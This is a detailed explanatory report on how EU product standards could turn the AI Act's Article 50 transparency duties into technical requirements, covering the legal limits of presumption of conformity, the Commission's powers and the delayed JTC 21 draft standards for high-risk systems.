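# How European standards turn the AI Act's transparency duties into technical requirements

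## The AI Act's transparency duties and the EU system of product standards

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and regulates systems according to risk. It bans a few practices, sets detailed requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, and places few requirements on most others. Article 50 adds disclosure duties for systems that can mislead people about what they are talking to or looking at. These duties are short and general. For instance, marks on generated content must be "robust", but the article doesn't specify how much cropping or compression a mark must survive. European product law has a long-established method for turning such general terms into measurable requirements. Private standards bodies write the technical detail, and the law gives special legal effect to following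 it.

### Who owes what for a single image

Suppose an advertising agency asks a chatbot for a lifelike picture of two real footballers outside a stadium and publishes it in a campaign. The European Commission gives an almost identical example of a deepfake in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, a non-binding interpretation of Article 50 published on 20 July 2026.

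The company that offers the chatbot is the provider, the Act's term for whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The provider must ensure that the chatbot informs the agency's staff that they are dealing with AI, and that the picture carries a machine-readable mark of its artificial origin. The agency is the deployer, because it uses the system under its own authority and for professional purposes. It must label the picture so that people who see the advertisement know that it was made with AI. The provider's mark is not enough to inform them, because it can only be read with a detector, which is software that checks content for a mark.

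Small changes to the facts can change who has which duties. A sportswear brand that merely ordered the campaign, with no say in whether or how the agency used AI, is not a deployer, and neither is the designer on the agency's payroll. A social network that only hosts the picture has no duty under Article 50 either, though the Commission urges platforms to keep marks and labels intact. A football fan who makes the same picture at home and posts it for fun does not have to label it, because the Act exempts purely personal, non-professional use. The provider must still give the fan's picture a machine-readable mark. This is the only disclosure that Article 50 guarantees for that picture, so much depends on whether the mark works.

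The Act's provider and deployer roles are broad. A provider outside the EU falls under the Act if people use its system's output in the EU, and Article 50 also applies to open-source systems. A firm that retrains someone else's image generator and offers it under its own name becomes the provider of the new system. A company that builds a generator and makes deepfakes with it is both provider and deployer.

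### Article 50, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, requires providers to design AI systems meant to interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The Commission takes that test from the "average consumer" of EU consumer law and applies it strictly, holding that general awareness that chatbots exist is not enough. It considers the use of AI obvious in a coding assistant available only to professional developers, but not in a helpdesk chatbot on an online platform. Spam filters and recommender systems are not covered because they have no two-way exchange with people. AI agents that make bookings or handle correspondence are covered, and the Commission adds that they must disclose on whose behalf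 they act, which the paragraph itself does not require.

The need for standards is greatest in paragraph 2. Providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text must ensure that the output carries a machine-readable mark and is detectable as artificial. Their technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". How much a provider must do also depends on the type of content and its limitations, the cost of a solution, and the "generally acknowledged state of the art", for which the paragraph cites technical standards as a possible guide.

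Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency as Architecture*, objected that a provider cannot work out from this text whether a given watermark (a signal woven into the content itself) is good enough. The text defines none of the four qualities in a testable way and does not settle who decides what is feasible. They wrote in March, before the Guidelines appeared, and the European Commission has since answered part of the objection. It interprets feasibility as objective, so it does not vary with a provider's resources. It takes the state of the art to mean accepted good practice, not necessarily the newest experimental research, a definition from its own request for standards on high-risk systems. The central objection still stands, however, because the Commission attached no figure to any of the four qualities.

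The Commission confines the marking duty in paragraph 2 to machine-readable marks, and visible labels are covered only by paragraph 4. Schmitt and colleagues therefore seem to be mistaken when they also read into paragraph 2 a duty to label output for human readers. Paragraph 2 does give people a means of checking. The Commission treats marking and detection as separate elements, both compulsory, so a provider that marks its images but makes no detector available has not complied.

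The paragraph exempts systems to the extent that they assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input. Spellchecking, translation, removing red-eye and colouring a black-and-white photograph are exempt, but summarising a text or replacing a face is not. The European Commission also excludes several other kinds of output, including source code, single words, image captions, messages between machines, and strictly technical material that stays within a company. These exclusions do not appear in the article; the Commission derives them from the article's purpose and from proportionality. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with authority, so a provider that relies on them takes some legal risk.

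Paragraph 2 applies to AI systems, including general-purpose ones, but does not explicitly cover the models they are built on. A model developer may build in the mark, and a system provider may rely on it, but the provider remains responsible for showing that the result complies.

Paragraph 3 applies to deployers of two kinds of biometric system. Emotion recognition systems infer feelings or intentions from biometric data such as faces, and biometric categorisation systems use such data to sort people into groups, for example by age. Deployers must tell people exposed to the system that it is operating, though Article 50 does not require them to explain why. The Commission gives the example of a notice at every entrance to an exhibition room where cameras assign visitors to age groups.

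Paragraph 4 contains the labelling duties, which also fall on deployers. The first covers deepfakes, which are AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission reads "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic but invented person can count, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower cannot. Content can be a deepfake even if the deployer did not intend to deceive anyone. If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, the deployer must still disclose it, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work.

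The other labelling duty covers AI-generated or manipulated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. It does not apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper can therefore omit the label from an AI-written article if its editor has checked the facts. A website that posts AI-written articles on EU policy without anyone reading them must label them, even if it runs a spellcheck first.

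All four paragraphs make exceptions for fighting crime, in slightly different wording. But a police chatbot through which the public reports offences must still identify itself as AI. For all four duties, paragraph 5 requires the information to be clear, distinguishable and accessible, and to reach people no later than their first interaction or exposure. Paragraph 6 does not affect the high-risk rules or other transparency laws. Under paragraph 7, the Commission encourages codes of practice on marking and labelling and assesses whether they are adequate. If it finds one inadequate, it may impose common rules.

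### Transparency towards deployers

The Act also uses "transparency" in a second sense. Its definition in recital 27, part of the explanatory preamble, covers both making people aware that they are dealing with AI and "duly informing deployers of the capabilities and limitations" of a system (quoted in Barata Mir, 2025, *Transparency Obligations for All AI Systems*). Article 13 covers the second by requiring providers of high-risk systems to tell deployers, their professional customers, what they need to know to use the system properly.

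Both duties apply to emotion recognition, because every such system that the Act does not prohibit is high-risk. If a shop buys one, Article 13 requires the system's maker to inform the shop, and Article 50 requires the shop to inform its customers. Meeting one duty does not help to meet the other, so a shop that receives a thorough technical manual must still inform its customers, for example with a sign at the door.

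### Dates, fines and authorities

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers of generative systems already on the market before that day until 2 December 2026 to comply with paragraph 2 but did not delay the other paragraphs. A chatbot launched in 2025 that also generates pictures therefore had to identify itself as AI from August and mark its pictures from December. Deepfakes made before 2 August need no retroactive label, but AI-written text from before that date needs one if a deployer publishes it later and the labelling duty otherwise applies.

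The same law postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 13, to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The shop with the emotion recognition cameras must therefore put up its sign sixteen months before the maker has to give it any information under Article 13. The European Parliament and Council gave the late arrival of standards as one reason for the delay. They let Article 50 start on time, apart from the four-month concession, even though the Commission was still describing harmonised standards for detection as yet to emerge in July 2026.

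A breach of Article 50 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion therefore faces a fine of up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million faces at most €300,000. The 2026 amendments extended this rule to small mid-caps, which are companies that have just outgrown the small and medium-sized category. EU institutions face fines of up to €750,000.

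Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police product rules, do most of the enforcement. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions. With some exceptions, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has exclusive competence over systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It has the same competence over systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission's question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, describes the AI Office's role as limited. That seems to understate it, since companies such as OpenAI and Google run their best-known chatbots on their own models. If the footballers' picture came from one of those chatbots, the AI Office would check the mark and a national authority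 would check the agency's label. Anyone who suspects a breach may complain.

### How a standard acquires legal force

The AI Act borrows much of its structure from the New Legislative Framework (NLF), the EU's common model for product law, in which legislation sets general requirements and standards supply the technical detail. The idea goes back to the "New Approach" of 1985. Under the EU's Toy Safety Directive of 2009, for example, a toy car for a two-year-old, and any part that comes off it, must be too big for the child to swallow or inhale. The directive leaves the measurement to the European standard EN 71-1, under which a tester places the loose part in a cylinder about 32 millimetres wide. The toy fails if the part fits entirely inside.

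The Commission first sends the European standards bodies a standardisation request, asking them to write standards for a particular law, such as the toy safety directive. The standards they write in response are called harmonised standards. The Commission assesses each one and, if satisfied, publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal, a step known as citation. From then on, a toy that meets the standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities take it to meet the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A manufacturer may ignore the standard, but must then have an outside body examine the toy. The European Parliament or a member state can object to a cited standard, and the Commission can withdraw the reference.

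Three organisations write these standards. CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, covers most ordinary products, including toys. CENELEC covers electrical equipment, and ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, covers telecommunications and related technologies. The European Commission described standardisation as a private, market-driven and consensus-based activity in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Commission officials attend the meetings on AI as observers and comment on drafts, but do not write the standards or vote.

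CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission's current request to them dates from 2025 and covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43 of the Act, so it includes the transparency duties in Article 13 but not those in Article 50. Article 40, which creates the presumption of conformity, likewise covers the rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models but not Article 50. Article 50(2) therefore requires marks to be robust and reliable, but no technical test yet carries a presumption of conformity with that requirement. A voluntary Code of Practice, published on 10 June 2026, supplies technical detail in the meantime, though the European Parliament and Council noted in recital 41 of the amending law that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

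## From legal duty to cited standard, and whether Article 50 can take this route

Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012, the EU's general law on standardisation, sets out how a requirement in a product law becomes a cited standard. The procedure is the same for toys, medical devices and AI systems. It has eight steps, and a standard can fail at any of them. The table shows the version used by CEN and CENELEC, as ETSI has its own voting rules.

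| Step | What happens | Who can stop the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission sets out what the standard must cover and by when, and a committee of member states votes on the request | The Commission, by not asking, or a qualified majority of member states |
| Acceptance | The standards body has one month to accept or refuse | The national standards bodies, whose representatives alone take this decision |
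| Drafting | Experts in a technical committee write the text and seek consensus | The committee, by failing to agree |
| Public enquiry | National standards bodies collect comments in their own countries and vote on the draft | The national bodies, by weighted vote |
| Formal vote | The same bodies vote on the final text, unless a positive enquiry makes a second vote unnecessary | The national bodies, by weighted vote |
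| Assessment | The Commission compares the standard with its request and with the law | The Commission |
| Citation | The Commission publishes the reference in the Official Journal, with or without restrictions | The Commission |
| Formal objection | A member state or the European Parliament argues that the standard falls short of the law | The Commission, which can keep, restrict or withdraw the reference |

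The Commission has most control at the beginning, when it decides whether to ask for a standard, and at the end, when it decides whether to cite it. In between, it has no vote. It cannot rewrite a finished standard, so if it notices a defect late, the text has to go back to the committee. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission acknowledged that this used to happen often when it relied on outside consultants to assess standards.

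For AI, the Commission does the assessment itself. At the time of the reply, seven of its officials were registered observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. In February 2025, about a dozen officials, some from the Commission's in-house science service, reviewed all the existing draft AI standards. CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on their progress and on how well small firms and civil society can take part.

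An enforcement case can also lead to a formal objection. Suppose a national authority orders a high-risk AI system off the market even though its provider followed a cited standard, and concludes that the standard was at fault. Article 81 of the AI Act covers this situation, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act. If another authority or the Commission disputes the order and the Commission then finds the order justified, the Commission must start the objection procedure against the standard. The standard can then lose its legal effect for everyone who uses it.

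### What Articles 40 and 41 cover

Regulation 1025/2012 governs how a standard comes to be cited, but the presumption of conformity comes from the product law that the standard supports. In the AI Act, it comes mainly from Article 40(1), which applies to high-risk AI systems and general-purpose AI models. For high-risk systems, the presumption covers the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2, such as data quality, human oversight and the information owed to deployers. For general-purpose models, it covers the obligations in Chapter V, Sections 2 and 3. Article 50 is in Chapter IV, so on a plain reading, a provider whose image generator meets a cited standard on marking would not be presumed to comply with Article 50.

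Article 41 has the same limits. It allows the Commission to adopt common specifications, which carry the same presumption as a cited standard, but only after the ordinary route has failed. The Commission must first have requested a standard, and one of four problems must have followed: no standards body accepted the request, the standard missed its deadline, it did not comply with the request, or it dealt inadequately with fundamental rights. The Official Journal must also contain no reference to a suitable standard, with none likely within a reasonable period. Providers that depart from common specifications must show that their solution is at least equivalent. If the Commission later cites a suitable standard, it must repeal the overlapping specifications.

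All this applies only to the high-risk requirements and the model obligations. Even if CEN and CENELEC accepted a request for a marking standard and delivered it five years late, the Commission could not adopt common specifications under Article 41.

A provider that applies standards cited under Article 40 may avoid an outside assessment. For example, Article 43 lets the maker of the shop's emotion recognition cameras assess its own system if it has fully applied those standards. If they don't exist, and no common specifications replace them, the maker needs a notified body, an outside assessor that a member state has designated. No standard can give the shop a comparable advantage in meeting its duty under Article 50(3) to put up a sign. The provider of an ordinary image generator wouldn't gain one either, because the Act does not require anyone to assess the generator's marks before launch.

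A wider reading of Article 40 is possible but weak. Its best support is recital 121 of the AI Act, which describes harmonised standards as a means of showing conformity with the regulation's requirements, without singling out those for high-risk systems. But recitals help to interpret articles and cannot add to them, and Article 40(1) names the specific chapters and sections it covers.

The rules for general-purpose models offer another possible route. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful models to reduce systemic risks, and it grants them a presumption of conformity if they follow a harmonised standard. Such a standard could conceivably include watermarking as a safety measure. A developer that followed it would be presumed to comply with Article 55, but a company that builds a chatbot on the model would still have to show that the chatbot's output meets Article 50(2), because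 the marking duty falls on the provider of the system.

The 2026 amendments strengthen the narrow reading. The European Parliament and Council changed Articles 40, 42, 43 and 50 in a single law, less than a month before the transparency duties began to apply. They also extended the use of AI standards elsewhere. For instance, machinery makers may rely on AI Act standards to show conformity with the separate machinery law until that law has its own AI standards. The legislators did not add Article 50 to Article 40, although they could have done so with a few words.

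Article 79 is weak evidence that harmonised standards have nothing to do with Article 50. It lists shortcomings in those standards and breaches of Article 50 as separate reasons for an authority to restrict an AI system. But it also lists the standards separately from the high-risk requirements, which they do cover.

The amendment to Article 40 requires the Commission to request standards, or similar documents, that help firms comply with the AI Act and other product laws together. Makers of medical devices that contain AI, for example, must comply with several such laws at once. Osborne Clarke found it unclear whether the new wording replaces some or all of the existing paragraph 2. The wording in the Official Journal resolves most of this uncertainty, because the new subparagraph "is added". The Commission therefore keeps its older duty to request standards for all the requirements in Chapter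 III, Section 2.

The new wording is still somewhat puzzling because it refers to a presumption of conformity with both Sections 2 and 3 of Chapter III, whereas paragraph 1, which the legislators did not amend, grants one only for Section 2. The difference could matter to providers of high-risk systems, since Section 3 includes the duty to run a quality management system. It does not affect marking, because Article 50 is in neither section.

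### A marking standard as evidence of the state of the art

A marking standard could still matter under Article 50(2) itself, because a provider's solution is judged partly against the state of the art, and technical standards can serve as a guide to it. A provider that meets a good standard could cite that as evidence that its marks are robust and reliable enough.

Suppose a European standard required an image watermark to survive the loss of half the picture and heavy compression. A provider passes the test, but an authority later finds that the detector misses one in five marked pictures after people send them through a messaging app. With a presumption of conformity, the authority would have to rebut it, for example by showing that the standard does not cover this kind of damage or that the product never met the standard. Without one, the provider would still have a strong argument, but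 the authority could weigh its own results directly against the provider's.

A provider that fails the test can use the same flexibility to argue that the test is unsuitable for its type of content, or that a cheaper solution is proportionate to the risk. Article 50(2) allows both arguments. The European Commission accepts less robust metadata in narrow cases, such as a car's built-in navigation system whose output cannot leave the vehicle.

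Article 50(2) is also less restrictive than Article 40 about where a standard comes from. Article 40 covers only harmonised standards with a reference in the Official Journal, while Article 50(2) refers to "relevant technical standards", which could include an international standard and perhaps a widely accepted industry specification for signed metadata. This gives providers more to choose from, but the Act doesn't specify which standard should prevail if two conflict. A standard the Commission requested would probably count for more than one a group of companies wrote, since harmonised standards are normally expected to reflect the state of the art under recital 121.

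Any such standard would carry less weight as it aged. The European Commission wants providers to keep adapting their marking and detection as the state of the art develops. If somebody published an easy way to strip a common watermark, passing an older test would be little evidence that the watermark was still robust. A provider with a presumption of conformity could keep relying on the old test until the Commission withdrew or restricted the reference, unless an authority showed that the provider's system broke the law. Under Article 50(2), the authority could take the new attack into account immediately.

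The Commission nevertheless expects harmonised standards to play a part in detection. Point 76 of the Guidelines requires providers to rely on publicly available, industry-standard detection solutions that any third party can implement. Where these do not exist, especially for watermarks in the early stage, providers may use their own detector or share one, as long as it works with those of other providers. The Commission wants this option to last only until "harmonised standards and a standardised provider-agnostic interoperable detection solution emerge", but gives no date.

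This need not conflict with Article 40. Regulation 1025/2012 defines a harmonised standard as one adopted at the Commission's request, whether or not it gives a presumption of conformity. The Commission could therefore request a harmonised standard on detection, and even cite it, without Article 40 giving it any special effect for Article 50. Alternatively, the Commission may have used "harmonised standard" loosely in point 76 and meant only a common technical standard.

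On either reading, the Commission would expect providers to stop relying on detectors of their own design once a detection standard existed, even though adopting the standard would give them no presumption of conformity. Because the Guidelines are not binding, a provider could dispute this expectation in court, but it would have to explain how its own detector was still interoperable when the rest of the market had moved to a common one.

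### Common rules under Article 50(7)

Article 50(7) gives the Commission another way to attach legal force to a technical test. If it considers a code of practice on marking and labelling inadequate, it may adopt an implementing act, a binding measure that puts the details of an EU law into effect. The act would set common rules for the duties in paragraphs 2 and 4. The Commission could copy a test from a standard into these rules or refer to the standard. The Guidelines state that the rules would apply to all providers and deployers with these duties, whether or not they had signed a code.

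This power differs from the one in Article 41 in several ways. The Commission would not need to request a standard first or wait for a standards body to miss a deadline. Article 50(7) contains no presumption, though binding rules hardly need one, because a provider that followed them would be complying with the law. It also contains no provision allowing providers to depart from the rules if they can justify an equivalent solution. A committee of member states would vote on the draft and could block it by qualified majority.

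The 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act and give it general validity throughout the EU. The European Parliament and Council made this change because codes have limited legal effect and, in their view, do not strictly need such approval. Recital 41 describes the change more broadly, as removing the Commission's power to adopt implementing acts under Article 50(7). But the article prevails over the recital, and it keeps that power only if the Commission deems a code inadequate.

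The Commission can therefore impose common rules if a code fails, but it can no longer make a successful code binding on everyone. As long as it considers the Code of June 2026 adequate, it cannot use Article 50(7) to write a marking test into law. But the assessment follows the procedure for codes on general-purpose models, under which the Commission regularly monitors whether a code achieves its objectives. If watermarks that followed the Code proved easy to remove, the Commission could presumably change its assessment and adopt common rules.

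The power to set common rules covers the marking and detection duties in Article 50(2) and the labelling duties in Article 50(4). The Commission also includes the general conditions in Article 50(5), such as clarity and timing. The power does not cover the duty to disclose that a chatbot is AI or the duty to notify people about emotion recognition. The Act provides no presumption of conformity for those two duties either, so the non-binding Guidelines are the main official guidance on how to comply with them.

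### Whether a request for Article 50 exists

Article 40 obliges the Commission to request standards for high-risk systems and, where applicable, for general-purpose models, but it does not prevent the Commission from requesting a marking standard as well. The Commission's existing request includes Article 17 on quality management and Article 43 on conformity assessment, which are both outside Chapter III, Section 2. Both articles concern high-risk systems, but their inclusion shows that the Commission does not limit its requests to the requirements for which Article 40(1) grants a presumption.

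That request has the reference C(2025) 3871. The European Commission sent its first request on AI to CEN and CENELEC in 2023, before the legislators had adopted the Act, and replaced it in 2025. The title of the newer request limits it to high-risk AI systems, and its list of articles does not include Article 50. The Commission mentions no separate request on detection in point 76 of the Guidelines, which would have been an obvious place to do so if one existed.

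The annual Union work programme, which sets out the Commission's priorities for European standards, is less conclusive. According to CEN and CENELEC, the 2026 programme contains 43 actions and puts AI and the data economy first among its five priorities. Their summary mentions JTC 21's work on safe, transparent and trustworthy AI and, separately, their own efforts to counter disinformation, but no standard for marking or detecting AI-generated content. The summary doesn't list the 43 actions individually, so the programme could still include one.

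The Rolling Plan for ICT Standardisation has even less legal force. This annual document links EU policies to standards that could support them, and its 2026 edition has a chapter called "Trust in Media". An action in the Rolling Plan does not oblige a standards body to start work. An action in the work programme does not either, because the Commission must still issue a formal request and a standards body must accept it.

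None of this shows that the Commission had requested standards for Article 50 by December 2026. A standards body may also write a marking standard on its own initiative. Without a Commission request, it would not be a harmonised standard, but it could still serve as evidence under Article 50(2).

### The proposed reform of EU standardisation

On 6 October 2026, the Commission proposed a new regulation to replace Regulation 1025/2012. It aims to cut the average time for setting a standard from six years to four (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). On those averages, a marking standard started in early 2027 would be ready in early 2033 under the present system and in early 2031 under the new one. Even four years would be long for a technology that changes as quickly as AI image generation.

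Other parts of the proposal could matter more for marking. The Commission wants to set clearer deadlines for the standards it requests and clarify when it may use common specifications. It would also allow wider use of technical specifications from outside the official system, and let other standards organisations contribute and firms use interim results to support conformity. These changes might suit signed metadata and watermarks, where companies already have working specifications but Europe has no cited standard.

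Adach (2026) welcomed the proposal in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, an article for OpenForum Europe, an organisation that supports open source software. She wrote that the current system had adapted poorly to fast-moving technologies, particularly software, and that the legal status of harmonised standards had become somewhat uncertain. The proposal also includes a Chief Standardisation Officer, a centre of excellence for European standardisation and new rules on transparency and inclusiveness.

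Common specifications were already gaining importance before this proposal. *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*, from KAN, a German organisation concerned with occupational safety in standards, traces this to the EU's focus on competitiveness. It points to the Omnibus IV legislative package of May 2025, in which the Commission proposed to make common specifications a regular part of EU product law. For marking, though, better procedures for standards or common specifications would not be enough, because neither could give a presumption of conformity with Article 50 unless Articles 40 and 41 of the AI Act were extended to cover it.

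The reform is part of the "European product act", which the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) described in June 2026 as three separate initiatives under one name: reviews of the Standardisation Regulation, the New Legislative Framework and the Market Surveillance Regulation, which governs how authorities check products. In March, the European Commission (2026) said that it wanted the three to make EU product rules more coherent, and that it expected to propose the new market surveillance rules in the third quarter of the year. In *European Product Act*, CEN and CENELEC supported a joint revision but wanted the package to consist of two legal acts.

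The new standardisation regulation was still a proposal in early December 2026. On 6 November, Sweden's government sent it to Swedish organisations for comment (Regeringskansliet, *Remiss av Förslag till Europaparlamentets och rådets förordning om europeisk standardisering*, 2026). In SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December, three business associations welcomed the proposal's objectives but called for stronger representation of small firms. The European Parliament and the Council can still amend the proposal, and both must agree on a text before it becomes law. Until then, any request for a marking standard would have to follow the eight steps of Regulation 1025/2012.

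## The draft standard on transparency for high-risk AI systems

JTC 21 is drafting a standard for Article 13 under the full standards procedure, which does not apply to Article 50. This work is the closest guide to what a standard for Article 50 might look like and how long it might take to develop.

### What Article 13 requires

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately", as quoted in *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from VDE, a German electrotechnical association. Paragraph 2 requires instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct and clear. According to VDE's summary, the contents listed in paragraph 3 include the provider's contact details, the system's capabilities and limitations, any changes planned in advance, human oversight measures, hardware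 and maintenance needs, and how the system keeps logs.

Suppose the shop's emotion recognition cameras label a customer as irritated, with a score of 0.71. The manager needs to know whether 0.71 is a probability or a point on an arbitrary scale, whether the maker tested the system on people wearing sunglasses, and what the shop should never use it for. Article 13 is about whether the manager can interpret the output, so the maker could presumably comply without being able to trace every score through the neural network that produced it.

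### One draft becomes three

JTC 21 first planned to cover transparency in a broader document. In *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024), StandICT.eu, a project that funds European standards experts, reported that a working draft went to national experts on 12 November 2024. One part, prEN 18229-1 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard), covered logging, transparency and human oversight. In December 2025, JTC 21 still expected to open the public enquiry on this part on 23 January 2026, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce.

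The working group sent its final version to the Commission in early 2026, and the document was then split into parts. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards institute, shows that the institute registered a new Part 3 on transparency and human oversight in March. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed separate parts on logging, transparency and human oversight. The reason for the split is unclear. The Commission's review may have prompted it, or JTC 21 may have wanted to send each part to enquiry without waiting for the slowest.

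The transparency draft is now prEN 18229-2. Until early 2026, that number belonged to a draft on accuracy and robustness, so older articles that mention "18229-2" probably mean that earlier draft.

VDE still described the transparency part as a draft on 3 November 2026. It is unclear whether its public enquiry had begun by December. The other two parts had reached that stage. The logging part entered enquiry on 28 May, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, and Germany's enquiry on the human oversight part ran until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

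The transparency draft has a broad scope, which StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. JTC 21's unfinished projects are confidential, so the best public guide to the draft's likely structure is the logging part, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The logging draft opens with definitions, several taken almost word for word from the AI Act. Its main clause covers which events a system must log and how the provider must store and protect the logs. It then has a short clause on technical documentation and instructions for use, followed by Annex ZA, which links the standard to the legal requirements it aims to cover. The Commission cannot cite a standard without such an annex.

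The logging part also relies on an international standard for AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970. For transparency, the obvious counterpart is ISO/IEC 12792, which CEN and CENELEC adopted without changes in November 2025. The European draft, prEN 18229-2, probably draws on ISO/IEC 12792, though this is unconfirmed. The same JTC 21 working group is responsible for both, and the introduction to ISO/IEC 12792 presents it as a basis for regional standards.

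ISO/IEC 12792 is a taxonomy, a structured list of things someone might disclose about an AI system. The table of contents in iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025) divides them into four levels: the system's social and environmental context, the system itself, the model inside it, and the datasets. The standard has no Annex ZA, so in its present form it could not give a presumption of conformity with Article 13. It does not specify how much of this information a particular deployer needs.

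### Turning a phrase into a check

An assessor cannot directly check whether deployers can "interpret a system's output", because interpretation happens in the user's mind. The Commission's request calls for standards on Article 13, and JTC 21 has to break the phrase into smaller requirements that produce evidence an assessor can check. Candidates from ISO/IEC 12792 include expected outputs, intended purposes, functional limitations and precluded uses.

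As an illustration, a clause might require the cameras' instructions to explain what each score means, give its range and describe the conditions in which the maker tested it. An assessor could check this by reading the instructions and comparing them with the maker's test records. Annex ZA would link the clause to Article 13, so a maker that met the clause could rely on the presumption of conformity for that part of the article.

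CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the enquiry draft on quality management, distinguishes verification from validation. Verification confirms with objective evidence that a product or process meets specified requirements. Validation also establishes whether those requirements are adequate for the intended purpose. An assessor can verify that the camera's instructions explain the score of 0.71. To validate the explanation, the maker might give the instructions to twenty shop managers and count how many interpret sample readings correctly. If the final standard requires only that the instructions include an explanation, a maker could pass with instructions that few managers understand.

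### Documents, processes and measured performance

Requirements about documents are the easiest to check. If the camera's instructions must state its accuracy, an assessor can confirm in minutes that they do, but the stated figure could still be wrong.

Process requirements concern how an organisation works. The quality management draft includes requirements on design, data management, suppliers, changes to the system and monitoring after sale. An auditor might ask what the camera maker did when an update made the system less accurate in poor light. Good records would show that the maker has a working routine for finding and fixing such faults, but not that the camera now on the shop's wall is accurate.

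Testing the camera gives more direct evidence. JTC 21 is drafting prEN 18281 on evaluating computer vision systems. ETUC says it contains evaluation methods and guidance on how to select, apply and interpret them, but does not mention a pass mark. The toy standard EN 71-1 has both a method and a limit. If prEN 18281 has only methods, two laboratories could agree that the camera reads 81% of faces correctly and still disagree about whether that is good enough. The result might also not hold in a shop with different lighting or customers.

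Article 13 relies mainly on documents, which is reasonable for a duty to inform. But the instructions for use must also be correct, and an accuracy figure can only be correct if someone has measured it properly. A good transparency standard would therefore require test results to support the important claims in the instructions.

### Missed deadlines and new dates

JTC 21's standards were originally due in April 2025. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation to national officials, gives August 2026 as the new deadline under the second request. The high-risk rules were due to start applying that month, so companies would have had almost no time to use the standards even if they had arrived on time. By September 2025, JTC 21 expected only the first standards to arrive in the second half of 2026.

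Shorter-term forecasts also proved too early. In April 2025, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) forecast that drafts would enter public consultation one after another that summer, but the first entered on 30 October. According to its catalogue entry, the logging part was due to start its enquiry on 12 February 2025, but the enquiry started more than fifteen months later.

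ETUC reported that Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. The presentation to the Council attributed them to the novelty of the subject, the time needed for consensus, and the many experts who had never drafted a standard. These explanations are compatible, since a committee can have many members and still lack people who can write a testable requirement.

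CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes what the two bodies called exceptional measures, adopted in October 2025. They asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also decided that a draft with a positive enquiry would skip the formal vote, and that any comments from the enquiry would be held over for the next version. The aim was to have the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026. Skipping the vote saves time, but it could mean publishing a standard with faults that reviewers have already pointed out. According to *Improving the EN Development Process*, CEN nevertheless plans to make direct publication the default for European standards generally, with a formal vote only where technical changes follow the enquiry.

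The Commission also decided to assess every requested AI standard before its public enquiry. This adds an early step but should reduce late rejections. For example, the Commission found that the cybersecurity draft needed several improvements before it could support a presumption of conformity, and the drafting team thoroughly rewrote it.

The first draft to reach public enquiry was prEN 18286, on the quality management system that Article 17 requires of high-risk providers. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft failed the enquiry vote on both the number of national members in favour and the count weighted by population, and that it attracted 1,288 comments. It therefore could not skip the formal vote. JTC 21 scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March to settle disputed comments, and the formal vote on the revised text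 closed on 11 June, as iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows.

On 30 July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of EN 18286:2026. The standard took more than three years from the Commission's first request, although it covers how an organisation is managed and did not require JTC 21 to agree on a test for each kind of AI system.

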